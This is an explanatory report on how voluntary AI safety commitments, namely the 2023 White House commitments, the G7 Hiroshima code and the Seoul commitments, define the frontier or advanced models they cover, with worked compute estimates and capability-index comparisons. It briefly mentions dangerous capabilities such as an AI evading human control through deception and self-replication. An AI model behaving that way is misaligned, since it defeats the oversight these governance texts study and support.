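# How voluntary AI safety commitments define the frontier and advanced models they cover

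## How a text can say which AI models it covers

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies, usually made at a government's request, to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, protect those models from theft and report what they find. No law requires a company to sign, and the texts set no penalty for breaking a promise. Governments obtained three such texts in 2023 and 2024. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments from leading AI companies, covering models more powerful than the current frontier. On 30 October 2023 the G7 published the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of "advanced AI systems". On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen organisations agreed to apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced models.

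Those descriptions come from each text's scope clause, the sentence or footnote that says which models, systems or organisations the text applies to. A promise to test or report applies only to what the scope clause covers. If a company has promised a safety report with every frontier model, and its new release does not meet the clause's definition of a frontier model, the company can release it without a report and still keep its promise. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the Seoul text, lists eight numbered undertakings before the sentence that limits every mention of a model or system to frontier AI.

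*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that nobody can enforce or comply with a product regulation without a way to tell whether a given product is covered. When a law is unclear, some companies do more than they need to out of caution, while others do too little and are penalized. Companies that do too little under an unclear voluntary commitment face no such penalty, and outsiders cannot tell whether they broke the commitment or it never applied to them.

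### The choices in a scope clause

A text can define the models it covers by comparing them with other models, such as the best ones released so far, or by a fixed threshold, which is a set number that a model must pass. Whether a developer owes a safety report depends first on which kind of definition the text uses. For example, an invented developer, Larch, has just trained a model with 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, but its rivals already sell a better one. A clause for models "at least as capable as the best on the market" excludes Larch's model, while a clause for every model above 10^25 operations covers it. If Larch had finished the model two years earlier, before its rivals had anything as good, both clauses would have covered it.

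A relative definition stays current as models improve, provided someone knows how capable the best model is when the definition is applied. A fixed number is easier to apply but becomes outdated. Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives the example of US export restrictions on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, which set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that the government had to update the threshold six times within a decade.

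Drafters also have to choose what to measure. Governments worry about what a model can do, but capability is hard to test well, risk is even harder to measure, and nobody can test a model before it exists. So drafters often use a proxy that a developer can know in advance, such as the amount of computation in training, the size of the network or the cost. Suppose Larch finds a better training method and matches a rival's 3 × 10^25 model with only 6 × 10^24 operations. A clause with a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover only the rival's model, while one based on test scores would treat both the same. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes computation as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and definitions with several such layers tend to drift from their purpose. The paper also considers a novelty test like the one in American chemicals law,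 which treats any substance missing from a government list as new. Under such a test, a model would leave the category once regulators understood it well enough.

A text can apply to models or to systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it, including tools, filters and an interface. Suppose a developer connects an unchanged model to a web browser and a payment account. The developer then has something new to test under a clause about systems, but not under a clause about models. Filters, by contrast, may make a product refuse requests that the bare model would answer.

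Larch may also decide not to sell the model. For eight months, its engineers use it in-house to write software, including code for the model's successor. Larch has no duties during those months if the clause applies only to public release, but if the clause covers development or any use, the duties start before any customer has seen the model.

Some clauses also set conditions on the developer. A clause limited to companies with more than $200 million in yearly revenue would not cover nine people at a university who released a model as good as Larch's, even though anyone could download the model.

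Someone has to decide whether a text covers a particular model. If Larch declares that its model falls short of the best and publishes no report, an agency with the right powers could ask for the test results and overrule the company. A voluntary text ordinarily gives no one that role, so each signatory (a company that has agreed to the text) interprets the clause for itself. An agency can also revise a definition faster than a legislature can, though *Legal Considerations* estimates that the normal American procedure for changing a rule takes several months to several years.

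### Training compute and how to estimate it

The most common fixed threshold is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This total is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled. The total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second.

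The usual estimate needs two inputs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. The factor of six is approximate. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations as the network makes its prediction, and in about four more as the training procedure works out how to correct it. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this "standard approximation" to a range of open models. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those active parameters.

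Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both inputs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) the company's Llama Team reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The team gives the same figure, which is almost four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Meta would have needed about 2.6 times as much computation to reach 10^26, the usual threshold in United States law.

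A model's size alone is a poor guide to how it compares with other models, because models of the same size can differ widely in training compute. *UberWeb* includes two models with eight billion parameters each. One was trained on 1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the other, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

A compute threshold also needs a rule for which computation to count, and there is no agreed standard. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. They leave out trial runs and later fine-tuning. Suppose a developer spends 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and another 10^24 on fine-tuning. The model exceeds a threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if the fine-tuning is counted.

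Two trends make any fixed compute threshold outdated. According to the same article, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, and many models soon exceed a threshold that only one or two companies could once reach. However, better algorithms improve models about as much every nine months as doubling the compute budget would, so models below the threshold come to match those the drafters had in mind. The article recommends treating the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny and providing a way to update it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise presents the threshold as an "initial filter".

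### Where "frontier" came from

Researchers were already writing about "frontier" models in the first half of 2023. The fullest early attempt to turn the word into a category for regulation came that July, the month of the White House commitments. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put the public at grave risk. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon and evading human control through deception. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers.

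The word "could" in the definition brings in models that might turn out to be dangerous, so that precautions begin before anyone knows whether they are. The definition excludes narrow models, even harmful ones, such as a drug-discovery system that produced over 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. The paper says more targeted rules would suit such systems better.

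The paper also concedes that its definition is too imprecise for law. Applying it requires judging how likely a model is to be dangerous, which is much of what the regulation was supposed to determine. An appendix therefore considers alternatives. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be simple and objective, and a developer could check it before training began. At the prices of the time, a run of that size would have cost nearly $100 million or more in computation alone. But someone could take an openly released model just below the threshold and train it further until it crossed. The appendix also considers regulating only models stronger than the most capable ones already shown to be safe. However, a developer cannot easily predict which of two models will be stronger, and a new algorithm or better data may make a model risky even if it is smaller.

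Some of the authors preferred to leave danger out of the definition. They defined frontier development as any work that aims at new and broad capabilities, such as training models with more compute than those already in use.

Later usage defines a frontier model as one that is among the most capable of its time. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, describe frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. They take this definition from the Seoul commitments and trace it, with minor changes, to the British government's introduction to its 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A commitment that uses this definition covers a harmless model at the top of the field but may not cover a dangerous one that is a generation behind.

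### The dispute over the word

Not everyone accepts the term. The title of Helfrich's 2024 article in *AI and Ethics*, which Schuett and colleagues cite, urges people to "reject so-called 'frontier AI'".

One complaint is that the term "frontier" is vague, since experts disagree about where the frontier lies. Maas adds that courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean. He also doubts that any definition of AI is neutral, because each one treats some feature of the technology as the one that matters.

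Another complaint is that the word "frontier" favours developers. They know best how their unreleased models compare with competitors' models, so under a relative definition they can position a release to fall inside or outside it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged a related risk in their own proposal, that regulators who depend on private companies for expertise may end up with rules that favour the industry. Focusing on the frontier can also draw attention away from other models. The post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* recommends "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that governance should not stop at those.

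Defenders of the category reply that strict duties need a cutoff, because outside testing and tight security cost money and most models do not warrant them. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a blanket exemption for models below about 10^26 FLOP, so that small and academic developers, whose models add little to the overall risk, would know at once that the rules did not apply to them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* addresses "a very small number of AI organisations" and warns that some of its practices are not meant for less capable systems.

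This is a good answer to anyone who wants the same duties for every model, but a weaker defence of the word "frontier". A fixed numerical threshold spares the university group just as well as a ranking does, and it gives a company less room to decide that its own release carries fewer duties.

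## The White House commitments of 2023: models more powerful than the current frontier

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House commitments on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight numbered commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. One sentence before the list, labelled "Scope", limits what the commitments apply to. OpenAI republished the whole text on its website with that sentence unchanged.

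### The July scope clause, phrase by phrase

The limit applies only "where commitments mention particular models". A commitment that mentions no model, such as a promise to support research, therefore applies regardless of which models the company is building.

Where the limit applies, the commitment covers only "generative models", which produce text, images, sound or other content. Software that only sorts or scores things, such as a program that flags suspicious bank transfers, is not covered, however capable it becomes.

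A generative model must also be "overall more powerful" than its rivals. The White House did not define power or name a test for it. "Overall" seems to call for a judgement across many abilities, so a model that beat every rival at chemistry but trailed them at everything else would not qualify. The drug-discovery system that proposed thousands of poisons was generative, so "overall" is the word that excludes it. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took a similar view in the center's annotated copy of the announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). He thought the commitments would not apply to systems narrower than GPT-4.

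The clause compares a new model with "the current industry frontier". In parentheses, it gives the example of models more powerful than "any currently released models", and names OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. A new model must be more powerful than all four to be covered, so only the strongest of them affects the threshold.

Image generators have a separate standard, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The bracketed list includes no audio or video models, although the fifth commitment covers watermarks for AI-generated audio. The developer of a voice-cloning model would have to decide whether to compare it with other voice generators or with GPT-4.

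No model already released that day could meet the clause, because it covered only models more powerful than any already released. A later model that only equalled GPT-4 would also fall outside it, as Fist pointed out. The Seoul footnote of 2024, by contrast, includes models that match the best. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of generative models.

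Three days before the announcement, Meta had released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Paul Scharre, Fist's colleague at CNAS, noted that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 model appeared online within a day. The promises to test models and report on them did not apply to Llama 2 because it was weaker than GPT-4 and already public.

According to the announcement, the companies promised security testing of their "AI systems before their release". The limit to models beyond the frontier appeared in the accompanying document, so people who read only the announcement would have missed it.

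### Which of the eight commitments the clause limits

Five of the commitments use the words "in scope" or "within scope", and three do not.

| Commitment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Major public releases of new models within scope |
| 2. Sharing information on risks | No scope wording |
| 3. Security of model weights | Unreleased weights of models in scope |
| 4. Rewards for finding flaws | Systems within scope, or AI systems added to an existing reward programme |
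| 5. Watermarks for audio and images | Public systems within scope that the company introduces once its watermark exists |
| 6. Public reports | New, significant public releases of models within scope |
| 7. Research on societal risks | No scope wording |
| 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | No scope wording |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. The companies promised to look at biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, tool use, self-replication, and bias. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

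The five limited commitments are the ones that govern what a company does with a particular model. An outsider can check, for example, whether the company published a safety report with a model's release. It is much harder to show that a company has broken the seventh commitment, in which companies "commit generally" to advance safety research and privacy and to protect children. The scope clause therefore exempts older and weaker models from the commitments that are easiest to verify, but not from the vague ones.

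Release conditions narrow the duties further. If Larch keeps the most powerful model in the world in-house, it doesn't have to report on it, because the sixth commitment applies only to publicly released models. It does have to guard the weights, because the third commitment covers unreleased models. If Larch then posts those weights online, it has to report on the model but no longer has to guard the weights.

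The fourth and fifth commitments refer to systems within scope, but the scope clause covers only models. The natural reading is that a system is within scope when it runs a model within scope. Adding new tools to an older model would then not bring the product into scope, which is odd because the red-teaming commitment lists tool use among the risks to examine.

The commitments are voluntary, but whether a release falls within their scope could have legal consequences. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices and has treated some broken public promises as deceptive. A company accused of skipping a promised report could first argue that its model was never in scope.

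### Two readings of "current"

That defence may depend on what "current" means. It could refer to 21 July 2023, in which case new models are compared with GPT-4 for as long as the commitments last, or to the day a company releases its new model, which would make the comparison with the best model at that time.

The wording gives some support to both readings. "Currently released models", followed by a list of products, sounds like a description of the market on the day of signing. However, the list is introduced by "e.g.", and "industry frontier" ordinarily means something that advances. The commitments were also meant to last until regulation replaced them. The moving reading seems more natural, but no one was responsible for settling the question.

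Later data make it possible to work out which models each reading would have covered. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. In a 2026 table that marks record-setting models, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126.2 on its release in March 2023 and o1, an OpenAI model built to reason at length before answering, at 142.7 in December 2024. The figures below all come from this table. Another 2026 edition puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and gives o1 the same score. Epoch AI estimated these scores years afterwards, so the signatories did not have them when they released their models.

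The two readings agree for the first ten months. No released model in the table scored higher than GPT-4 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly did at the end of February 2024, and both readings cover Opus. They first disagree in May 2024, about Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-4o, which scored 128.8, on 13 May, and Gemini followed a day later with 127.2. Gemini therefore scored higher than GPT-4 but lower than GPT-4o, the best model at the time.

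| Release by a July signatory | Date | Score | Best score before it | Fixed-date reading | Moving reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | November 2023 | 118.3 | 126.2 | Outside | Outside |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | February 2024 | 126.5 | 126.2 | Covered | Covered |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | May 2024 | 127.2 | 128.8 | Covered | Outside |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | 126.9 | 130.0 | Covered | Outside |
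| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 129.0 | 130.0 | Covered | Outside |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, update (Google) | September 2024 | 132.7 | 136.6 | Covered | Outside |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 131.0 | 136.6 | Covered | Outside |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 136.6 | Covered | Covered |

Epoch's table lists 43 models and updates that the July signatories released between the signing and the end of 2024. The fixed-date reading covers the 19 that score above GPT-4. The moving reading covers only the seven that outscored every model available before their release day, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Under that reading, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would not have had to produce a safety report for any of the 43.

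The moving reading also makes a company's duties for a model depend on when its rivals release theirs. Google's September update of Gemini 1.5 Pro would have set a record two weeks earlier, when the best score was 130.0. But twelve days before the update, OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 136.6. A company has to red-team a model before release, when it cannot know whether a competitor is about to overtake it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

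The fixed-date reading avoids this problem, since a company can measure its model against GPT-4 at any time. But it covers more and more models as the field improves, including small and cheap ones. Google's Gemma 3 27B, a downloadable model from March 2025, scores 130.8. Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a ninth of GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25. Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, scores 142.4, about level with o1. The reading also covers GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that OpenAI said was not a frontier model. It scores eleven points above GPT-4 but well below the best models of its time. Under this reading, by 2026 a promise about models beyond the 2023 frontier would apply to almost any serious new language model.

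Some cases would be close even if the reading were settled. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for GPT-4 (120.8 to 130.1) contains the entire interval for Claude 3 Opus (122.1 to 128.9), so Epoch's data cannot establish that Opus was more powerful. There is also some doubt about which version of GPT-4 to use, because OpenAI updated the model in June 2023. The June version scores only 121.9. If that version were the standard, the fixed-date reading would also cover Meta's Llama 3 70B, which scores 122.6.

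### The request for a wider scope

In letters dated 16 August 2023, US Senator Mark Warner (2023) welcomed the July commitments but urged each of the seven companies to extend all of them to its less capable models. He objected that models below the threshold could also be misused, compromised or spread to dangerous actors, and argued that they can produce the most frequent examples of misuse because more people use them. He added that the companies did not appear inclined to extend the commitments, even to models they had released as open source.

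Warner also asked companies to commit to preventing the use of their models for nonconsensual intimate images, social scoring, real-time facial recognition, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons. These commitments don't require ranking models, because they depend on how a model is used rather than on how it compares with GPT-4.

One argument for a narrow scope is that only a few companies need to sign. Fist observed that the seven companies included most of those with the expertise and supercomputers to build a frontier system. He agreed that narrower systems would need regulation as well, but said so many developers can build them that securing voluntary commitments from all of them "would be near impossible".

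This explains why the White House did not seek a promise from every developer of narrow systems, but it does not answer Warner, who was writing to companies that had already signed. Covering Google's second-tier models, for example, would not require another company to sign.

The cost of testing is a better reason for leaving weaker models out. In Epoch's table, 24 of the 43 releases did not beat GPT-4, and the weakest of them probably gave malicious users little that they couldn't already get from other models. This argument is weaker for models near the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B came within about a point of the record when Meta released it, and anyone could download its weights. Under the moving reading, the commitments did not require Meta to publish a safety report for it.

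### The September text for eight more companies

On 12 September 2023 the White House announced a second round of signatories in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Warner had written to Scale AI and Stability AI in August to ask whether they would join.

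The new companies agreed to the same eight commitments with a different scope clause. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* compares models with the "most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", whereas the earlier clause referred to the industry frontier and listed named products.

The change made sense for these companies because few of them were likely to beat GPT-4 soon, so the July clause would have committed them to almost nothing. Salesforce's only model in Epoch's table, XGen-7B, scores 92.6, more than thirty points below GPT-4. Under the September clause, a Salesforce model with a score of 95 would require red-teaming and, if its public release was significant, a report.

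The next table compares the clauses on four releases. Of the three developers, only Nvidia signed the September text, so the other developers' rows show how it would have applied if they had signed. In the September column, "current" means as of the day of release.

| Release | Score | Developer's previous best | July clause, fixed-date | July clause, moving | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
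| Nemotron-4 15B (Nvidia, February 2024) | 107.2 | 104.4 | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 129.0 | 122.6 | Covered | Outside | Covered |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI, July 2024) | 126.9 | 128.8 | Covered | Outside | Outside |
| o1 (OpenAI, December 2024) | 142.7 | 136.6 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The "previous best" column includes only models that Epoch scored. Nvidia's 104.4 is the score for StarCoder 2 15B, which Nvidia built with several partners. Nvidia may have had stronger models that Epoch did not score.

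The September clause covers a weak developer's best new model but not a strong developer's second-best. Nemotron-4 15B is in scope and GPT-4o mini is not, although Nemotron scored nearly twenty points lower. This is backwards if the purpose is to catch dangerous models, but the clause works rather well if the purpose is to make each company examine whatever is new to it. It is also easier to apply, because a company can compare two of its own models in private, using the same tests, without information about its competitors.

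The September text has a loophole that the July clause lacks. The bracket in the July text compares a new model with released models, while the September text compares it with models the company has "produced". If Larch signed the September text and kept its best model in-house, it could sell a slightly weaker version and point out that this was not its most advanced model. It is also still unclear what date "current" refers to. If it means September 2023, every later model that beats the company's best from that month falls within scope, including second-tier ones.

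The clause has little to apply to when a company builds few models or none. A business that puts other companies' models into its products may never produce a model of its own to protect, test or report on. If it does build one, there may be no earlier model to compare it with, and the text has no rule for that case. The White House showed some awareness of the problem in the September text, which adds a passage recognizing that companies' responsibilities differ by role and asks for red-teaming of the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

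Apple joined in July 2024, but it is not clear which clause it accepted. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (White House, 2024) reported that Apple had signed "the voluntary commitments" and that 15 companies had made them the year before, which fits both texts. *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety* (Crouse, 2024) dated the commitments to September 2023, which suggests the later text, although the seven original companies had signed in July. Under the September clause, Apple would have to report on each significant public release that beat its own best model, whereas under the moving reading of the July clause, it would have to report only on releases that beat the best model in the industry.

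### An audit of the signatories

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the fullest check on whether companies kept these promises, had to deal with both clauses. It scored all 16 signatories on public evidence up to the end of 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each using wording from the commitments, such as "report limitations" or "external red-teaming". A company received one point for an indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the pairs, and the whole team discussed the rest.

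The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. The July signatories averaged 69.0% and the September signatories 44.6%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, had the six highest scores. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all July signatories, received the point for publishing safety evaluations.

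These scores measure what companies disclosed, which is not quite the same as whether they kept their commitments. Apart from the public reports, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company with excellent security would score zero for security if it had published nothing about it.

The researchers also did not test whether each model fell within scope. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, the model they judged to be its best-known or most capable at the end of 2024. They chose flagships because the September clause refers to each company's most advanced model and the July clause names several flagships. They acknowledged that other models might be in scope too.

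This is a sensible way to compare 16 companies, but it departs from both clauses, which cover only models that are better than some earlier model. A flagship may not be. Amazon, for example, lost a point because it described its red-teaming of the Nova models without publishing the results. Epoch scores Nova Pro, released in December 2024, at 123.9, a little below GPT-4. If that is right, Amazon's promise did not cover Nova Pro under either reading of the July clause, and the company published more about the model than it had to.

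Some companies also received high scores on commitments that did not apply to them. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for watermarking because it makes no audio or image models. Fourteen of the 16 companies received 100% on that commitment. The average was 92.2% across all 16 and 83.9% among the eight that build such models.

Weight security raised the opposite problem, since companies could lose points for failing to protect weights they largely do not produce. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The whole gap comes from Palantir, which the text lists among the companies scoring zero but the score table lists at 100%. Even the higher figure is the lowest average of the eight commitments.

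Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to individual companies or to a specific role in the supply chain, such as developing models or building products on top of them. A company that only builds products would then have commitments it could fulfill, and auditors would not have to choose a flagship model for a company that has none.

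## The Hiroshima code of conduct: "advanced AI systems" without a threshold

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023 and published the code of conduct on 30 October. The code lists eleven voluntary actions for developers. Several, including testing, public reports, protection of model weights and watermarks, resemble the White House commitments. The G7 called on organisations in general to follow the actions until governments had worked out more lasting rules. Unlike the White House, it did not announce the code with a list of companies that had agreed to it.

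### The opening sentence

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets its scope in its first sentence, which offers guidance to organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", including "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI ...". A bracket shortens this to "advanced AI systems", and the eleven actions use only the short form. The third action, for example, includes publishing transparency reports on "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems".

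Contracts often abbreviate in this way, and a lawyer would read "advanced AI systems" in the third action as short for the code's longer phrase. The action would then still cover only the most advanced systems. But anyone who reads it on its own will take "advanced" in its ordinary sense, which is much wider. Salesforce's XGen-7B, which is more than thirty points below GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, was never among the most advanced systems but could pass for advanced in that wider sense.

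Official descriptions have tended to drop the word "most" before "advanced AI systems". *Documents of Achievement*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, introduces the Hiroshima texts as a response to "advanced AI systems, including foundational models and generative AI". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a reporting scheme for the code. The scheme's first web page, *G7 reporting framework*, addresses "organizations developing advanced AI systems". The *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) from Business at OECD, which represents companies at the OECD, has an almost identical sentence but restores "most".

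Even with "most" restored, a developer could not work out exactly which systems the code covers, because the G7 gave no date, benchmark, compute figure or comparison model. The White House had named GPT-4 and four other products, and Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed the day the G7 published its code, used training compute. The plural in "the most advanced AI systems" presumably covers more than the single best system, but it could mean the top three or the top thirty. Llama 3.1 405B, which came within about a point of the record on Epoch's index, would probably qualify. Whether GPT-4o mini would is debatable, since it was about three points behind the record at its release.

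It is also unclear when a system stops being advanced. GPT-4 was plainly among the most advanced systems in October 2023, but by April 2026 Google offered a downloadable model that scored sixteen points higher. Under the third action, developers should keep their reports up to date, but the code has no rule on whether that duty ends once a system has fallen behind.

The clause is wider in two respects than the July White House text, which covers only generative models that are "overall more powerful" than their rivals. The word "including" leaves the G7's list open, so a narrow system could qualify if it was among the most advanced of its kind. The drug-discovery system that proposed thousands of poisons might qualify, and chemical weapons come first in the code's list of risks. The code also refers to systems rather than models, so an old model with new tools may count as a new advanced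 system that needs testing, and the first action includes tool use among the things to examine. However, the drafters did not keep strictly to this distinction, and several passages use "model/system".

### A risk-based approach in place of a threshold

The code tells organisations to follow the actions "in line with a risk-based approach" and in a manner "commensurate to the risks", rather than setting a numerical threshold. This means organisations should do more when the risks are greater.

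Under the first action, developers should give attention, "as appropriate", to seven kinds of risk, from weapons and hacking to self-replication and discrimination. The developer of a chatbot that answers questions about phone bills could reasonably spend little time on biological weapons, unlike the developer of a general model with expert knowledge of biology. Each organisation makes this judgement for itself, because the G7 set no risk levels and appointed nobody to check.

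This instruction is a sensible way to decide how much effort an organisation should put into an advanced system, but unlike a threshold, it doesn't define which systems are advanced. On the lawyer's reading, a system a generation behind the leaders stays outside the code however dangerous it is. The instruction is also circular, because only testing can show how much testing a system needs, a problem Anderljung and colleagues had conceded in their own definition.

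The code sets no conditions on the developer's size or type. Organisations that endorse it may come from academia, civil society, business or the public sector, and this list is not exhaustive. The code would cover a university group with a model as good as those of the leading developers, whatever the group's budget.

The code also applies before a product goes on sale. Organisations should apply its actions at all stages, from design to use, "when and as applicable". Under the code, Larch should test its best model and guard the weights even if it keeps the model in-house. Only the transparency report depends on a release.

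The G7 called the list of actions a "living document" and promised to review and update it. The governments could therefore address the complaint that "advanced AI systems" is vague by adding a threshold once they agreed on one. They can also put off that decision, and a future revision doesn't help a developer who wants to know today whether its model is covered.

### Organisations that use AI

The code's companion text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, has almost the same eleven headings. It also has the same bracket and shortened phrase, but it addresses organisations "developing and using" the most advanced systems. It adds that the principles should apply to "all AI actors", again when and as applicable. The matching sentence in the code refers to all stages of the lifecycle and doesn't mention actors. The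 principles therefore cover a hospital that buys a chatbot but builds no AI itself, while the code does not.

The principles have been applied well beyond frontier AI. Canada's industry department, ISED, applies them to small firms that use AI in its *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*. A workshop for the toolkit found that such firms had the most trouble with the principles on assessing risks throughout a system's life, monitoring it after deployment, and using technical standards. The first two are hard for a company that cannot inspect the model it has bought.

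Canada had already published a voluntary code in September 2023, a month before the G7's. It covers "advanced generative AI systems" and, like the G7 code, sets no numerical threshold for "advanced". It describes these systems as generative systems with general-purpose capabilities, and it applies both to firms that develop them and to firms that manage their operation, with further measures for systems available to the public. A company can tell whether its system fits this description, and which measures apply, without comparing it with other companies' systems. The Canadian code is narrower than the G7's in that it excludes non-generative systems, but it more clearly covers businesses that only run another company's model.

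### The reporting framework

The G7 had promised to develop ways of monitoring the code, and the OECD built a reporting framework at its request. The framework opened in February 2025. Organisations answer a questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

The fullest outside study of the first round is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two American policy institutes. They reviewed the 24 submissions received by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They report that the OECD defines an advanced AI system for this purpose as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A spam filter meets that definition, so if this is the working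 test, the word "advanced" excludes almost no AI systems.

The questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections, on matters such as risk evaluation, security and watermarking, but none asks an organisation to list the systems that its answers cover. One asks how "new significant releases" appear in the organisation's public documentation, and the organisation decides which releases are significant.

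So each organisation chose its own scope. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the 24 reported on company-wide practices, ten mixed company policies with documentation of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). Companies told the OECD they had been unsure which approach it wanted.

### What five organisations reported on

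The submitters included 18 large organisations, three medium-sized ones and three with fewer than ten employees. Their reports ranged from nine to 60 pages, and length had little to do with how advanced the submitter's AI was.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is only ten pages long, and most of its answers refer the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub website. The only model it names is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months earlier; older models such as Claude 3 Opus are not named. According to the report, Anthropic publishes a model card, system card or addendum "with each model release". That goes further than the code, which calls for reports only on significant releases of advanced systems.

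OpenAI's *Transparency Report* (2025) is three times as long and more informative about methods. It describes the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches the policy's "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. The report says that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, examined GPT-4o before its launch, and it also cites outside tests of o1. But its section on risk evaluation does not list the models that went through these procedures, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a smaller model received the same treatment as GPT-4o.

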